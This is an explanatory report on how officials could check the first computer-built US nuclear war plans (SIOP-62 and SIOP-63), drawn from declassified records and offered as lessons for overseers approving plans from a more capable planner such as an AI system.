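# How to challenge a strategic plan made by a more capable computer planner: lessons from early nuclear war planning

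## The first computer-built nuclear war plan and the officials who had to approve it

The Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP) was the United States' plan for nuclear war from 1961 to 2003. It set a target and an arrival time for every bomber and missile committed to the attack. The first version, SIOP-62, was named for fiscal year 1962. A new body, the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS), wrote it in about four months of 1960. The JSTPS worked near Omaha, Nebraska, at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force command that held the long-range bombers, most of the missiles and the planning computers.

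The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services and their chairman), with the President above them, had to approve the JSTPS's plan but could not calculate such a plan themselves. Officials who must approve a plan drafted by an AI system may be in much the same position. In this report, the planner is whoever or whatever produces the plan, whether a staff with computers or an AI system. The overseer is the person or body that must approve, change or reject the plan but cannot produce it.

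### Why one plan replaced several

Before 1960 SAC planned its own nuclear strikes, and the commanders in Europe, the Atlantic and the Pacific planned theirs. This worked tolerably well while SAC had nearly all the weapons, but by the late 1950s even a fighter-bomber could carry a megaton bomb. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961), the text of a briefing for President Kennedy, puts SAC's share of the scheduled targets in March 1960 at only about half. More than one commander often had an interest in the same target, so two commands might both bomb it, or one might send its aircraft through the other's explosions.

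From 1955 the commanders tried to resolve this at annual conferences. In mid-1960 Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, complained to President Eisenhower that nobody at the conferences could settle disputes. He added that the Navy did not plan to deliver some of its warheads until about fifteen days into a war, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*. Eisenhower wondered aloud about giving the Joint Chiefs six months to produce an integrated plan and replacing them all if they failed. Gates agreed, then pointed out that only SAC had the resources to do it.

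The matter became urgent because the Navy's Polaris submarines would carry ballistic missiles to sea from late 1960, and nobody had settled who would choose their targets. Fairchild's official history of the Chiefs, *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy*, describes a deadlock that began in December 1958. The Air Force wanted one command over all strategic weapons, including Polaris. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, wanted the Joint Staff, which served the Chiefs in Washington, to write the target list and the plan. General Lyman Lemnitzer of the Army wanted the Chiefs to issue a broad strategic plan and leave the attacks to regional commanders.

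Gates settled the dispute on 16 August 1960. General Thomas Power, SAC's commander, also became Director of Strategic Target Planning, with an admiral as his deputy and a staff from all the services. Gates created no new command, and the submarines stayed with the Navy. In *Thinking About America's Defense*, Kent (2008) claims he came up with the idea as an Air Force colonel. Fairchild gives more of the credit to General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, who had suggested a similar arrangement a year earlier.

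Burke took his objections to Eisenhower on 11 August. According to Burke's own account, published as the State Department's *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, Eisenhower thought it made little difference who wrote the plan, since the Joint Chiefs would be able to check it. Burke replied that an organization unable to make the plan would have great difficulty checking it, especially in a hurry. He also expected SAC to produce a completely different target list and plan from the ones the Joint Staff would have produced. If Burke was right, choosing the planner also meant choosing what kind of plan would result, and Eisenhower was wrong to call the choice procedural.

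### How guidance reached the planning staff

The guidance for SIOP-62, meaning the written instructions the plan had to carry out, started from Study 2009, a secret government study by a staff under Lieutenant General Hickey. The study compared attacks on mainly military targets, attacks on mainly cities and industry, and an "optimum mix" of both, and favored the mix. Eisenhower approved that concept on 12 February 1960. He also approved a minimum of 75 percent for assurance of delivery, the probability that at least one weapon reaches the point of release for a target.

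The Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs then had to turn a concept into orders. In *Letter From Gates to Goodpaster*, Gates sent the White House a draft that divided up the work. The Joint Chiefs would be responsible for targeting policy, and Power's staff would write a national target list and the SIOP to carry it out. The Chiefs would review and approve both and decide when the plan took effect. The draft called for a "minimum list of targets" and set numerical goals, including a 90 percent probability of severe damage to military targets tied to nuclear delivery. If a commander disagreed with Power about tactics or the use of forces, Power would decide, then highlight the dispute when he presented the plan. The Chiefs had a liaison group in Omaha, but their formal notice of a dispute would come from Power after he had ruled on it.

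Gates's draft called for destroying cities and industry "to the extent necessary to paralyze" the enemy economy. When the Joint Chiefs of Staff later described the policy to Kennedy, the goal was the general level of destruction indicated in Study 2009. A reader without the study could argue about whether an economy would be paralyzed, but not about a level of destruction defined only by reference to the study. Gates's draft allowed even Power to see only selected portions of the study, on a strict need-to-know basis.

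The planners also wrote rules for themselves, which ranked below the guidance. Blouin and Ingelido (1960), in *Note From the Secretaries to the JCS*, passed on the minutes of a JSTPS policy committee that met on 14 September 1960. The Chiefs' liaison group had two of the committee's 23 places. The committee resolved to assign only as many weapons as the desired destruction required, and to use "realistic probability factors" in calculating the number. Gates's draft gave no values for these factors, which left the planners in Omaha to decide what counted as realistic.

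### In what sense the planner was more capable

SAC had run an IBM 704 at Offutt Air Force Base since 1957. BRL's survey of American computers, *IBM 704* (1961), lists its uses there as target analysis, finding the best aiming points, estimating planned damage, war games and weather forecasting. Outside organizations could not get time on it. But the survey shows the same model at a Navy ship-design laboratory, the National Bureau of Standards and many aircraft companies, so a rival planner could have found a machine. SAC's advantage was that it also had the target files, the programs, people who knew how to use them, and control over who else could see them.

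Staffing mattered a great deal. Gates's draft conceded that the Joint Staff was not "organized, manned or equipped" to keep a target list. In *Army participation in the NSTL/SIOP*, Blackburn (1960) counted 146 Air Force officers and men in the JSTPS, 41 from the Navy, 10 from the Army and 3 Marines, with an Air Force officer at the head of every division. Blackburn was a Navy planner trying to recruit the Army as an ally, and his memo reads as advocacy, but he did record the opposing argument that each service should have places roughly in proportion to the forces it contributed. He worried that the Joint Chiefs would slowly lose any close knowledge of the country's main war plan, and that officers who had never worked on a SIOP would have no standing to dispute one.

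Secrecy made it even harder for officials to check the plan. On 15 August 1960 Burke told Gates that the Chiefs would need all the raw, working and finished data to analyze it, and Gates agreed, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1960). But Strategic Air Command's *History of the Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff* (1964) reports that by the end of 1961 the Joint Chiefs had barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans. This excluded one obvious source of independent expertise.

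The 704 only ran the programs people gave it, and between September 1959 and February 1960 it ran well for about 85 percent of the hours its operators tried to use it. George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's science adviser, went to Omaha with two colleagues for briefings on 3–5 November 1960. The briefers stressed how objective their procedure was and how much of it the computers did. Kistiakowsky reported in *Memorandum From Kistiakowsky to Eisenhower* that the procedure involved so many successive steps of human judgment that the machine calculations seemed "of very secondary importance". In two important places, the staff had worked out an answer by computer and then redone it by judgment. He still thought the plan was the best available in the circumstances and advised putting it into effect.

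The JSTPS was more capable than its overseers in the sense that it could produce a detailed, workable plan and they could not. It does not follow that the staff's estimates were better than anyone else's, or that its judgment about how much destruction was enough deserved special deference.

### The size of SIOP-62

The planners began with more than 80,000 possible targets in a catalog called the Bombing Encyclopedia and cut them to 3,729 installations they judged essential to attack. Many of these were close together, so one weapon could destroy several. The staff chose 1,060 aim points ("desired ground zeros" in the documents) to cover them all.

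With full preparation, the United States would have launched its entire force in a preemptive strike on warning of a Soviet attack. That strike would have sent over 3,200 nuclear weapons to 1,060 aim points, according to the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University that seeks the release of secret records. The alert force, the part kept ready for immediate launch, would have retaliated with 1,706 weapons on 725 aim points. The target list included at least 130 cities in the Soviet Union, China and allied countries.

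Other documents give slightly different figures. Kennedy's briefing listed 1,685 weapons for the alert force and 3,267 weapons on 2,244 bombers and missiles for the full force, which needed at least 14 hours to prepare. The staff kept amending the plan as forces changed, which may explain the differences.

The Joint Chiefs told Kennedy that about 800 of the aim points were military, and that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole". He could withhold strikes on some countries or kinds of target, but they warned that doing so carried grave risk. A plan built this way is hard for outsiders to change because its parts depend on each other. Later bombers relied on earlier weapons to clear their routes, so an official who wanted to remove one group of targets had to know what else depended on it, and only the planners could readily say.

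### What it means to contest a plan

Contesting a plan means identifying an assumption in it, showing what follows from that assumption, and getting the planner to defend or change it. Disliking the result is not enough. Eisenhower reportedly said later that SIOP-62 frightened the devil out of him, but that reaction didn't identify an assumption that Power could have been made to justify. A challenge can also succeed when the plan stays the same, if the planner gives good reasons and the overseer can judge them.

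Critics of SIOP-62 made three complaints that are easy to confuse. Each requires different evidence, and different people have the power to act on each.

**The aim is wrong.** The commandant of the Marine Corps objected that the plan attacked a single list of communist countries without distinguishing those at war with the United States from those that were not. Better calculations could not have resolved this objection, because the guidance itself treated the "Sino-Soviet Bloc" as one enemy. It was up to the President, the Secretary and the Chiefs to change that guidance, and General Power could fairly have answered that he was following orders.

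**The inputs are wrong.** Planning factors are the estimated numbers that go into the calculation, such as the share of warheads expected to fail. People can agree on the aim and still disagree about these estimates. Kent remembers the Army and Navy arguing that Strategic Air Command (SAC) overrated both its bombers' chances of getting through and the toughness of Soviet factories. SAC's history reports that the Atlantic and Pacific commands complained in 1961 that the method gave American forces too low a chance of success. On the bombers, the two accounts describe opposite complaints. Kent was writing nearly half a century later, and the critics may not all have held one view. Either way, saying that "the numbers are off" is of little use until somebody specifies which number is wrong and whether it is too high or too low. Tests and intelligence can then help check the claim.

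**The plan does not serve the aim.** A critic can accept the guidance and argue that the plan doesn't follow it. Blackburn did this when he wrote that the policy called for a minimum list of targets, but the JSTPS had produced an open-ended plan to use whatever forces it had. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr, 2007) gives him some support. It describes a target list in three parts: the installations the policy required, the air defenses in the way, and "other targets" of value and opportunity. The third part is hard to reconcile with a minimum list. The case is weaker on assurance of delivery. The plan averaged 85 percent, above the 75 percent in the guidance, but 75 was a minimum and nobody had set a maximum. A critic who thought 85 percent was excessive needed the guidance rewritten, so the objection was to the aim.

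SAC's side saw how much it could gain by defining the plan to suit itself. Kent proposed defining it as only the assignment of weapons to aim points. People could then endlessly debate bad weather, bomber losses, how tough the targets were and whether the damage was adequate as separate questions, while the plan itself went unopposed. Power used this argument at the approval meeting in December 1960.

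Kent's definition was clever but only half sound. The planners had added weapons to each aim point until they reached the desired assurance of delivery, so the number assigned depended on the factors in dispute. If the estimate of bomber losses changed, the assignments should have changed too. An overseer who accepted the definition unknowingly gave up the chance to challenge those factors.

### From 1960 to 1991

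The Joint Strategic Target Planning Staff (JSTPS) wrote the nuclear war plan for 31 years, according to U.S. Strategic Command's *History*. For most of that time, presidents asked for more choices, and civilian officials had little way to check whether the plan provided them. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) dates the first real civilian control over the process to the mid-1980s.

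| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Eisenhower approves the "optimum mix" of targets | Fairchild |
| August 1960 | Gates creates the JSTPS | Fairchild |
| November 1960 | Kistiakowsky examines the planners' methods | Kistiakowsky |
| December 1960 | The Joint Chiefs approve SIOP-62 | Fairchild |
| April 1961 | SIOP-62 takes effect (on the 1st, or by Kennedy's briefing the 15th) | Strategic Air Command; Joint Chiefs of Staff |
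| August 1961 | The Navy's simulation of SIOP-62 reaches Omaha | Strategic Air Command |
| October 1961 | New guidance for SIOP-63 reaches Omaha | Strategic Air Command |
| August 1962 | SIOP-63 takes effect | Burr |
| 1974 | A Pentagon directive orders a range of limited and major attack options | Burr |
| 1980–1981 | Presidents Carter and Reagan issue new targeting directives | Burr |
| Mid-1980s | Pentagon civilians gain some control over the planning | Burr |
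| 1990 | The SIOP Targeting Review finds more strategic weapons than deterrence needs | U.S. Strategic Command |
| September 1991 | President George H. W. Bush announces nuclear cuts and a new Strategic Command | U.S. Strategic Command |

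## Trace how the plan was calculated

An overseer can't contest an assumption until someone finds it. The most direct way to find one is to pick a single result, such as a decision to send three weapons to a certain airfield, and trace it back. The trace should show which number led to the third weapon, who chose that number, and whether anyone overruled the computer along the way.

In 1960, hardly anybody outside Omaha could have traced how the plan was calculated. Burke told his senior officers in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers* that the target list was not available when Gates and the Joint Chiefs met on 1–2 December to approve SIOP-62. They relied on Power's presentation, and the Navy also relied on what its own officers had seen while working on the plan. Declassified records now show most of the steps, although censors have removed some of the numbers and parts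 of the method.

### From a list of installations to aim points

For SIOP-63, the planners started from the Target Data Inventory, a shorter list than the Bombing Encyclopedia. With help from the Army and Navy, the Air Force had compiled this inventory of about 12,000 installations of tactical or strategic value. Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63 describes the later steps. Based on that history, the table shows which work was done by computers and which by people.

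| Step in making SIOP-63 | Computers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Not mentioned | Listed about 12,000 installations |
| Selection | Stored the chosen targets on tape | Decided which had strategic significance and met the guidance |
| Scoring | Not mentioned | Weighed each target's worth |
| Grouping | Joined neighboring installations into "target islands" | Not mentioned |
| Aim points | Found the fewest points that met the damage criteria | Set the damage criteria |
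| Trial weapon | Not mentioned | Weighed nearby cities, fallout limits and the weapons available |
| Assignment | Not mentioned | Matched aircraft and missiles to aim points |
| Routes | Processed the data cards | Wrote the flight plans |
| Timing | Resolved conflicts between arrival times | Checked the flight data first |

Selection accounted for most of the cuts to the list of candidate installations, and it is the least documented step. In SIOP-62, it removed more than 95 percent of the candidates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the staff had analyzed and screened the list, but did not give the criteria for deciding which installations were essential. The number of installations judged strategically significant for SIOP-63 is still secret.

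Grouping installations was more mechanical. The computer treated neighbors such as a steel works, a munitions factory and a railroad yard as one island and looked for a spot on it to aim at. In SIOP-62 each aim point covered an average of about three and a half installations. *First Substantive Release of Early SIOP Histories* (Burr, 2007) gives 1,043 aim points, 706 of them in the Soviet Union. This total comes from SAC's history and is slightly lower than the one in Kennedy's briefing.

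Somebody decided what the program should look for, and a reviewer who checked only the arithmetic would have missed that decision. For SIOP-63, the program looked for the smallest number of aim points. GAO's *Strategic Weapons* (1991), a description of the process by Congress's audit office, reports that the planners' later model looked for points where the lowest-yield weapon could do the required damage. These goals can conflict, because an aim point that has to cover more installations will often need a higher-yield weapon.

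The islands also mixed different kinds of target. Kistiakowsky noted that military and urban targets were often so close together that the planners treated them as one complex and placed the aim point to do the most damage to the whole. An official who later wanted to spare cities could not simply remove them from the plan, since some of their aim points also covered military targets. In SIOP-63 the staff had to assign each aim point to one of three tasks, which at least showed its main purpose.

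### Points for military targets and points for cities

The planners ranked targets by giving them points. In Burke's account, military installations and military and government control centers got ALFA points, while urban and industrial targets got BRAVO points. SAC had used both systems before, but they were not compatible, and the "optimum mix" called for a single ranking. The planners therefore invented OMEGA points to merge the two. Burke called OMEGA points an arbitrary judgment with "no real mathematical validity."

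Suppose, with invented figures, that a bomber base has 10 ALFA points and a steel town has 5 BRAVO points. The base is worth twice as much as the town only if an ALFA point and a BRAVO point are worth the same. If a BRAVO point is worth six-tenths of an ALFA point, the town is worth 3 ALFA points. That exchange rate can't be calculated, because it depends on how much the United States wanted to destroy steel towns compared with bomber bases.

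Making such a judgment was proper, since any plan to attack both kinds of target requires one, stated or not. The problem was that planners in Omaha made it and everyone else received it as a score. An overseer who saw only the final ranking would have had no reason to suspect that it contained a policy decision.

Burke was Power's main rival and had every reason to find fault, but the Joint Chiefs also thought the scoring needed work. Strategic Air Command (SAC) reports that the Chiefs told the planners to study improvements. The Navy wanted a system that would serve all the commands, not just SAC. By December 1960 SAC was developing a new system, and the Navy was trying to produce its own at the David Taylor Model Basin, a ship-design laboratory.

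The meaning of the labels is a little uncertain. *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, describes Bravo targets as non-nuclear military ones. But Burke had just heard the planners explain their method, so his definition is probably safer. As a result of the merger, only 41 of the alert force's aim points were air defenses by April 1961, according to a Navy message cited in the same post.

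How much the points mattered is less clear. Burke thought they had largely governed the target list. Kistiakowsky thought human judgment had outweighed the point system, among other things. They could both be right if the points shaped the list and judgment then shaped the attack. But if Kistiakowsky was right about the whole process, the plan might have changed little even if a critic had forced the planners to fix the OMEGA points.

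### Assigning weapons, routes and arrival times

For SIOP-62 the staff assigned weapons roughly in the order in which they would arrive: ballistic missiles, then forces based near the Soviet bloc, then forces from the United States. The alert force took the highest-priority targets. The follow-on forces, which needed time to prepare, made success against those targets more likely and extended the attack to others. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the plan contained no specific factor for the survival of American bases. The planners allowed for the possible loss of bases by assigning each target weapons from different places and types of base, so that one Soviet strike would be less likely to stop them all.

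Strategic Air Command describes how the staff planned a single sortie (one aircraft's or missile's mission) in SIOP-63. A planner chose a sortie, took an aim point from the priority list, studied the enemy's defenses and sketched a route. If the sortie could fly the route and deliver the weapon, the planner provisionally committed the sortie and then applied the "degrading factors", estimates of what might go wrong. If the chance of arrival was low, the planner tried to improve the mission. If that failed, the planner assigned a different sortie to the aim point and, where possible, gave the original sortie a new aim point.

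The history does not define "low". This method also does not guarantee the best overall match, because each choice uses up a sortie that might have been more useful against another target. The result can therefore depend on the order in which the planner takes the targets.

Accounts differ on how much of the matching of weapons to targets was done by computers. George Rathjens, who examined SIOP-62 with Kistiakowsky, remembered a computer code that allocated weapons until they reached the desired level of destruction (American Archive, *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with George Rathjens, 1986*). Kistiakowsky wrote in his memo at the time that people redid some of the machine's work. The matching was still largely manual two decades later. Walker's *Strategic Target Planning* (1983), which draws on his time as a JSTPS staff scientist, explains that analysts matched each weapon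 to a target themselves and used the computer mainly to manage information.

Walker defended this arrangement, arguing that a "black box" could not replace the analysts because somebody had to catch errors at each stage and keep new data from constantly disrupting the plan in the field. That is a good argument for keeping people in the process, but it does not excuse failing to record their decisions. A reviewer can rerun a program with the same inputs and get the same answer, but needs to know an analyst's reasons to check a decision.

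The planners set the routes next. In SIOP-62 the first weapons would hit defenses on the edge of the Soviet bloc, and later aircraft would fly through the gaps, which the planners called corridors, and bomb their way inward. Where defenses were too dense for a corridor, aircraft would fly low. For SIOP-63 the staff put each sortie's details on a pair of machine-processed cards and sent them to the commands that owned the forces. The commands wrote full flight plans, from takeoff to the base where the aircraft would land after its attack.

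The flight plans came back to Omaha in late May 1962. The staff checked them and fed them into a computer, which adjusted arrival times so that American weapons would not destroy American aircraft. The planners then produced a timing sheet for every sortie. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, told Burr that later missile crews had something similar. If a missile missed its first launch time, the crew had to wait for the next open window in the schedule.

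The computer had its clearest role in timing, which raised the fewest policy questions and came last. The planners began assigning forces in January and had mostly finished by 19 April, but the Joint Chiefs did not approve the plan until 19 June. Anyone who objected then to how the staff had scored the targets was asking them to redo months of work. By 1991, according to GAO, the planners were briefing Pentagon civilians on targets and aim points before the plan was complete, which gave the civilians a better time to object.

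### From one weapon to an estimate of damage

Damage expectancy is the probability that a target suffers the required damage. GAO gives the formula the planners used in 1991:

damage expectancy = probability of arrival × probability of damage

probability of arrival = survival before launch × reliability × penetration

Survival before launch is the chance that the enemy does not destroy the weapon on the ground or in port. Reliability is the chance that the equipment works, and penetration is the chance that the weapon gets past the defenses. The probability of damage depends on the weapon's yield, accuracy and detonation height, and on the target's size, hardness and distance from the aim point.

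Suppose a missile has a 0.95 chance of surviving, a 0.85 chance of working and a 0.90 chance of getting through. If it arrives, it has a 0.90 chance of doing the required damage. These figures are invented, but the calculation is the real one:

0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.654

Every factor looks fairly high, yet the missile fails about a third of the time. Some factors are products of several estimates. Strategic Air Command defined a missile's reliability as the product of four probabilities: that it is ready, that it launches, that it flies properly, and that its warhead works. Four estimates of 0.96 would give the 0.85 used here. A reviewer who asks only for "the reliability figure" will not see the four estimates behind it.

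A second identical missile raises the damage expectancy to 0.88, which is 1 minus the product of the two chances of failure (0.346 × 0.346). The U.S. Air Force's *USAF Intelligence Targeting Guide* (1998) warns that analysts often make the mistake of combining the probabilities of damage first and applying the probability of arrival afterwards. For these two missiles, that mistake gives 0.72. The result can never rise above 0.727, the chance that a single missile arrives, however many missiles the planner adds. An analyst trying to reach 90 percent this way would wrongly conclude that no force was large enough.

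The correct method assumes that the missiles fail independently. If both sit at the same base and one Soviet warhead can destroy them together, the second adds less than the formula gives. The planners therefore had good reason to draw weapons from different bases.

Assurance of delivery is the chance that a weapon reaches its target, regardless of its effects there. The missile in the example has a 0.727 chance of arriving, just short of SIOP-62's 75 percent minimum, so the target needs a second one. But SIOP-62 had no specific factor for survival before launch. Without that factor, which is 0.95 in the example, the chance of arrival is 0.765 and one missile is enough. Under a fixed minimum, one modest factor can double the number of weapons on a target or make no difference, depending on how close the chance of arrival already is to the minimum.

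The answer is also only an average. Strategic Air Command defined damage expectancy as the average damage if the attack were run many times. Walker pointed out that an average is a reasonable guide to an attack with thousands of weapons, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out, but a poor guide to an attack with a few. He compared the two atomic bombings of 1945. The Hiroshima bomb exploded within a few hundred feet of the aim point. On the second mission, cloud hid the city of Kokura, so the crew flew on to Nagasaki, bombed through a gap in the cloud and missed by several thousand feet or more.

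### How scores turn into an allocation of weapons

Damage expectancy measures what a weapon would do to a given target, but not whether that target deserves the weapon more than another does. Hugh Everett, a physicist who worked on weapons analysis for the Pentagon, published a general method for solving such allocation problems in 1963. It uses a Lagrange multiplier, which here acts as the minimum gain needed to justify using a weapon. SAC's account of SIOP-63 describes no such method, and Everett's paper appeared after that plan had taken effect. The method still shows clearly how a score can determine where a weapon goes.

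Let V be the expected value of what a plan destroys and N the number of weapons it uses. The planner sets a penalty per weapon, λ, and finds the plan with the largest V − λN. Everett showed that no other plan can destroy more expected value with the same number of weapons or fewer. Such a plan would have a higher V and no larger penalty, so its V − λN would exceed that of the chosen plan, which is already the largest possible.

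This makes a large problem much easier because, if the targets don't affect each other, the planner can treat each one separately. It keeps adding weapons to a target as long as the next weapon gains at least λ. It then raises or lowers λ until the total number of weapons assigned matches the stockpile. The method can miss the best plan for some stockpile sizes, for instance when a defended target is hardly worth attacking with one weapon but well worth attacking with five.

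Suppose two targets are worth 10 and 5, and each weapon has a 0.6 chance of destroying its target. The first weapon aimed at the more valuable target has an expected gain of 10 × 0.6 = 6. A second weapon aimed at the same target matters only if the first fails, so it adds 10 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

| Gain from | Target worth 10 | Target worth 5 | Second target rescored to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weapon | 6.0 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
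| Second weapon | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Third weapon | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

If a weapon must gain at least 2, the more valuable target gets two weapons and the second target gets one. If the second target is then rescored from 5 to 3, as happened to the steel town when a BRAVO point was worth less, its first weapon gains only 1.8, so it gets none. The target drops out of the attack because its score changed, even though the weapons and their chances of success are the same.

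That result depends on keeping the minimum gain at 2. Suppose the planner has three weapons and must use them all. After the rescoring, the third weapon can gain 1.8 on the second target or 0.96 on the first, so it still goes to the second. The second target loses its weapon only if its score falls below 1.6. SIOP-62 was closer to this case, since it used all the forces the commands had committed. An overseer who had a target's score lowered and then saw no change in the plan might have concluded that the scores didn't matter, when the plan stayed the same because the planners were using up the stockpile. It is worth asking whether the planner has fixed the stockpile or the minimum gain.

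### What Kistiakowsky found

Kistiakowsky made the best contemporary attempt to trace how SIOP-62 was calculated. Rathjens, who worked for him, recalled that the Navy had pushed for the inquiry because it feared that the Air Force would use the plan to strengthen its own position. Eisenhower gave Kistiakowsky written instructions. Rathjens first went to Omaha alone for a couple of days to look around, then returned with Kistiakowsky and Herbert Scoville of the CIA for the November briefings.

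They first traced where the method had come from. The staff was closely following Study 2009 in choosing targets and setting damage levels, and that study had itself followed SAC's earlier war plans. Kistiakowsky therefore described SIOP-62 as a refinement and expansion of SAC's plans "rather than a brand new approach." If Study 2009 had borrowed its criteria from SAC, its agreement with SAC's new plan was weak evidence for the planners' approach, though it could easily have passed for independent support.

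Kistiakowsky found that judgment outweighed the machine calculations, and he thought some uses of the machines might be unsound. He called the procedure for assigning weapons complex and its logic "not wholly clear." People had redone the computer's work in two parts of the plan, which the released text does not identify.

Censors have also withheld three of his four reasons for reviewing the procedures. Strategic Air Command's history probably includes much of what they withheld. It reports that he questioned the damage criteria, which he thought might lead to overkill and inflated force requirements. He also questioned the heavy emphasis on military targets whether the United States struck first or second, some of the computer programming, and the use of follow-on forces when the alert force alone would do such extensive damage.

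His most useful warning was that poor methods would matter more with smaller forces. He thought they would have no grave consequences while the planners had the whole alert force, because there were so many weapons that expected damage would be extremely high anyway. But the staff would later have to plan for the weapons that survived a surprise attack. Poor allocation would then waste scarce weapons and might produce false "evidence" that the United States had too few.

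In the two-target example, suppose the goal is to destroy an expected value of 11. Three weapons are enough if two are aimed at the more valuable target and one at the other, which gives 11.4. A planner who puts all three on the more valuable target gets only 9.36 and reports a shortage. The arithmetic in that report would be correct, so an overseer would have to try a different allocation to find the mistake.

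Rathjens also made a simple check. At the end of a visit, he asked for an atlas, picked the Soviet city that seemed most like Hiroshima, and looked up what the plan would do to it. In American Archive's interview, he remembered four weapons, one of about four and a half megatons, or 300 times the Hiroshima bomb, and three backups of more than a megaton each. He was speaking 26 years later, and he said he had favored the Navy's view that a much smaller force was enough. But the check required no computer or knowledge of the scoring system, and any official could understand the result.

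Rathjens recalled that the planners wanted a 97 percent expectation of destroying many targets, and Blackburn had reported assurance levels as high as 97 percent for about 200 aim points. If each weapon has a 60 percent chance of getting through, three weapons give a 93.6 percent chance that at least one does, and four give 97.4 percent. A demand for 97 percent alone could therefore have put four weapons on a city, though no released document shows that it explains this city's allocation.

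Kistiakowsky advised Eisenhower to put the plan into effect anyway, noting that the staff was following its directives and making good use of the available intelligence. He wanted a review of the directives and procedures to start at once, in time for the next plan. He also wanted more capable people to work on the computer programming, and suggested the Weapons Systems Evaluation Group, the Pentagon's own analysts. Power answered that the visitors did not fully understand his staff's procedures.

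The advice to go ahead followed from Kistiakowsky's finding, at least if the main worry was that the attack might fail. There were so many weapons that even bad allocation would leave few targets standing. For an official who thought the plan too destructive, the same finding was a reason to hold it back, because the surplus weapons that hid the planners' mistakes would also have hit people.

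## Test whether cautious estimates add up to an inflated plan

A plan can end up with far too many weapons even if nobody asks for a surplus. The planners only have to be a little cautious about each estimate, because the calculation multiplies the estimates together.

The missile in the earlier example had a 0.654 chance of doing the required damage. If each weapon has a chance p of success, and the weapons succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one of n weapons succeeds is:

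1 − (1 − p)^n

The second term is the chance that all the missiles fail. With p = 0.654, two missiles give an 88 percent chance that at least one works, as before, and three give 96 percent, so a planner who must reach 90 percent assigns three.

Suppose a careful staff lowers the four estimates behind that figure: survival from 0.95 to 0.85, reliability from 0.85 to 0.80, and penetration and damage each from 0.90 to 0.80. None of these looks unreasonable for a weapon never fired in a war. But p falls to 0.435. Four missiles now give 89.8 percent, just short of the goal, so the planner assigns five. Over 1,000 such targets, the plan needs 5,000 missiles instead of 3,000. If the original estimates were right, five missiles per target give 99.5 percent.

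### Change several estimates at once

A sensitivity test changes an input and measures how much the plan changes. In this example, changing one estimate at a time, the obvious way to run the test, would find nothing.

| Estimates lowered | Chance of success per missile | Missiles needed for 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.654 | 3 |
| Survival only | 0.585 | 3 |
| Reliability only | 0.616 | 3 |
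| Penetration only | 0.581 | 3 |
| Damage only | 0.581 | 3 |
| Survival, reliability and penetration | 0.490 | 4 |
| All four | 0.435 | 5 |

A planner could truthfully tell an overseer that no single estimate makes any difference, even if the estimates together inflate the plan. The overseer should therefore ask for one run with every disputed estimate at its middle value and another with all of them at their cautious values, then compare the total number of weapons. Changing one estimate at a time is still useful afterwards for finding which estimates contributed most to the difference.

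Sometimes one estimate accounts for nearly all of the inflation in a plan. In 1960 the Executive Office of the President calculated how many Soviet missiles it would take to have a 90 percent chance of putting a set blast pressure on a target. The best Soviet missile of January 1960, with 75 percent reliability and a typical miss of three nautical miles, would need 33. The best one expected by mid-1963, with 80 percent reliability and a typical miss half as large, would need only eight. The first figure implies that the better reliability alone would have saved two or three missiles. Better accuracy accounted for almost all of the remaining reduction, so an official with time to question only one number should have questioned the accuracy estimate.

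### What the planners argued about in 1961

The planning staff settled disputes one estimate at a time. Between August and December 1961, its policy committee argued over the planning factors for SIOP-63, and Power decided any it could not agree on. Strategic Air Command's history records the positions and the results.

| Estimate | SAC's representative wanted | Others wanted | Power's decision | Result for SAC |
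|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile warheads that are duds | 5 percent | 2.7 percent | 2.7 percent | Lost |
| Bombs that are duds | 5 percent | 2 percent | 5 percent | Won |
| Bombing error of certain all-weather aircraft | At least 3,000 feet when using radar | As little as 600 feet | Each command's own figure | Lost |
| Losses to unknown defenses | 1 percent per 100 nautical miles | No factor | 1 percent per 200 nautical miles, up to 10 percent | Split |
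| Losses to unknown hazards in low flight (the "clobber factor") | 1 percent per 100 nautical miles | No factor | No factor | Lost |
| Weather and darkness | Not recorded | No factor (Atlantic and Pacific commands) | Same factor as in SIOP-62 | Power overruled the two commands |
| Destruction before launch | No factor | Use it now (Army, Air Force) or only when assessing the plan (Navy, Marines, Atlantic, Pacific) | Use it now | Lost |

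SAC usually argued for the more pessimistic figure and often lost, even though its own commander, Power, made the decisions. For missile warheads, Power accepted a working committee's average of dud rates that ranged from less than 1 percent to 3.3 percent. For bombing error, SAC could still use its own figure for its own bombers, but it failed to impose it on everyone else.

Power did side with SAC on bombs. He reasoned that the crew had to do several things correctly before a bomb would work, and might make mistakes. That is a fair point, but a reviewer should check whether the planners had already allowed for those mistakes elsewhere. SAC's definition of weapon reliability covered release, arming, fuzing, duds and human error. If any other number in that product also included human error, including it in the 5 percent counted it twice.

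SAC took the optimistic side on how many weapons would be destroyed before launch. The history does not give SAC's reasons, though a factor for these losses would presumably have counted against bombers at known airfields more than submarines at sea. Some of the staff also questioned using figures from an old intelligence estimate. Power adopted the factor because he understood that the Joint Chiefs wanted it, and he promised to revise it when a new estimate arrived.

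The staff was running a sensitivity test on this question. Its computer study of SIOP-62, finished late in 1961, tried various levels of loss with a third and then half of the force on alert. It found that enemy attack, the factor SAC wanted to leave out, did more than anything else to reduce the number of aircraft and missiles that got off the ground. It also warned against relying on a single figure and recommended that future studies try a wide range.

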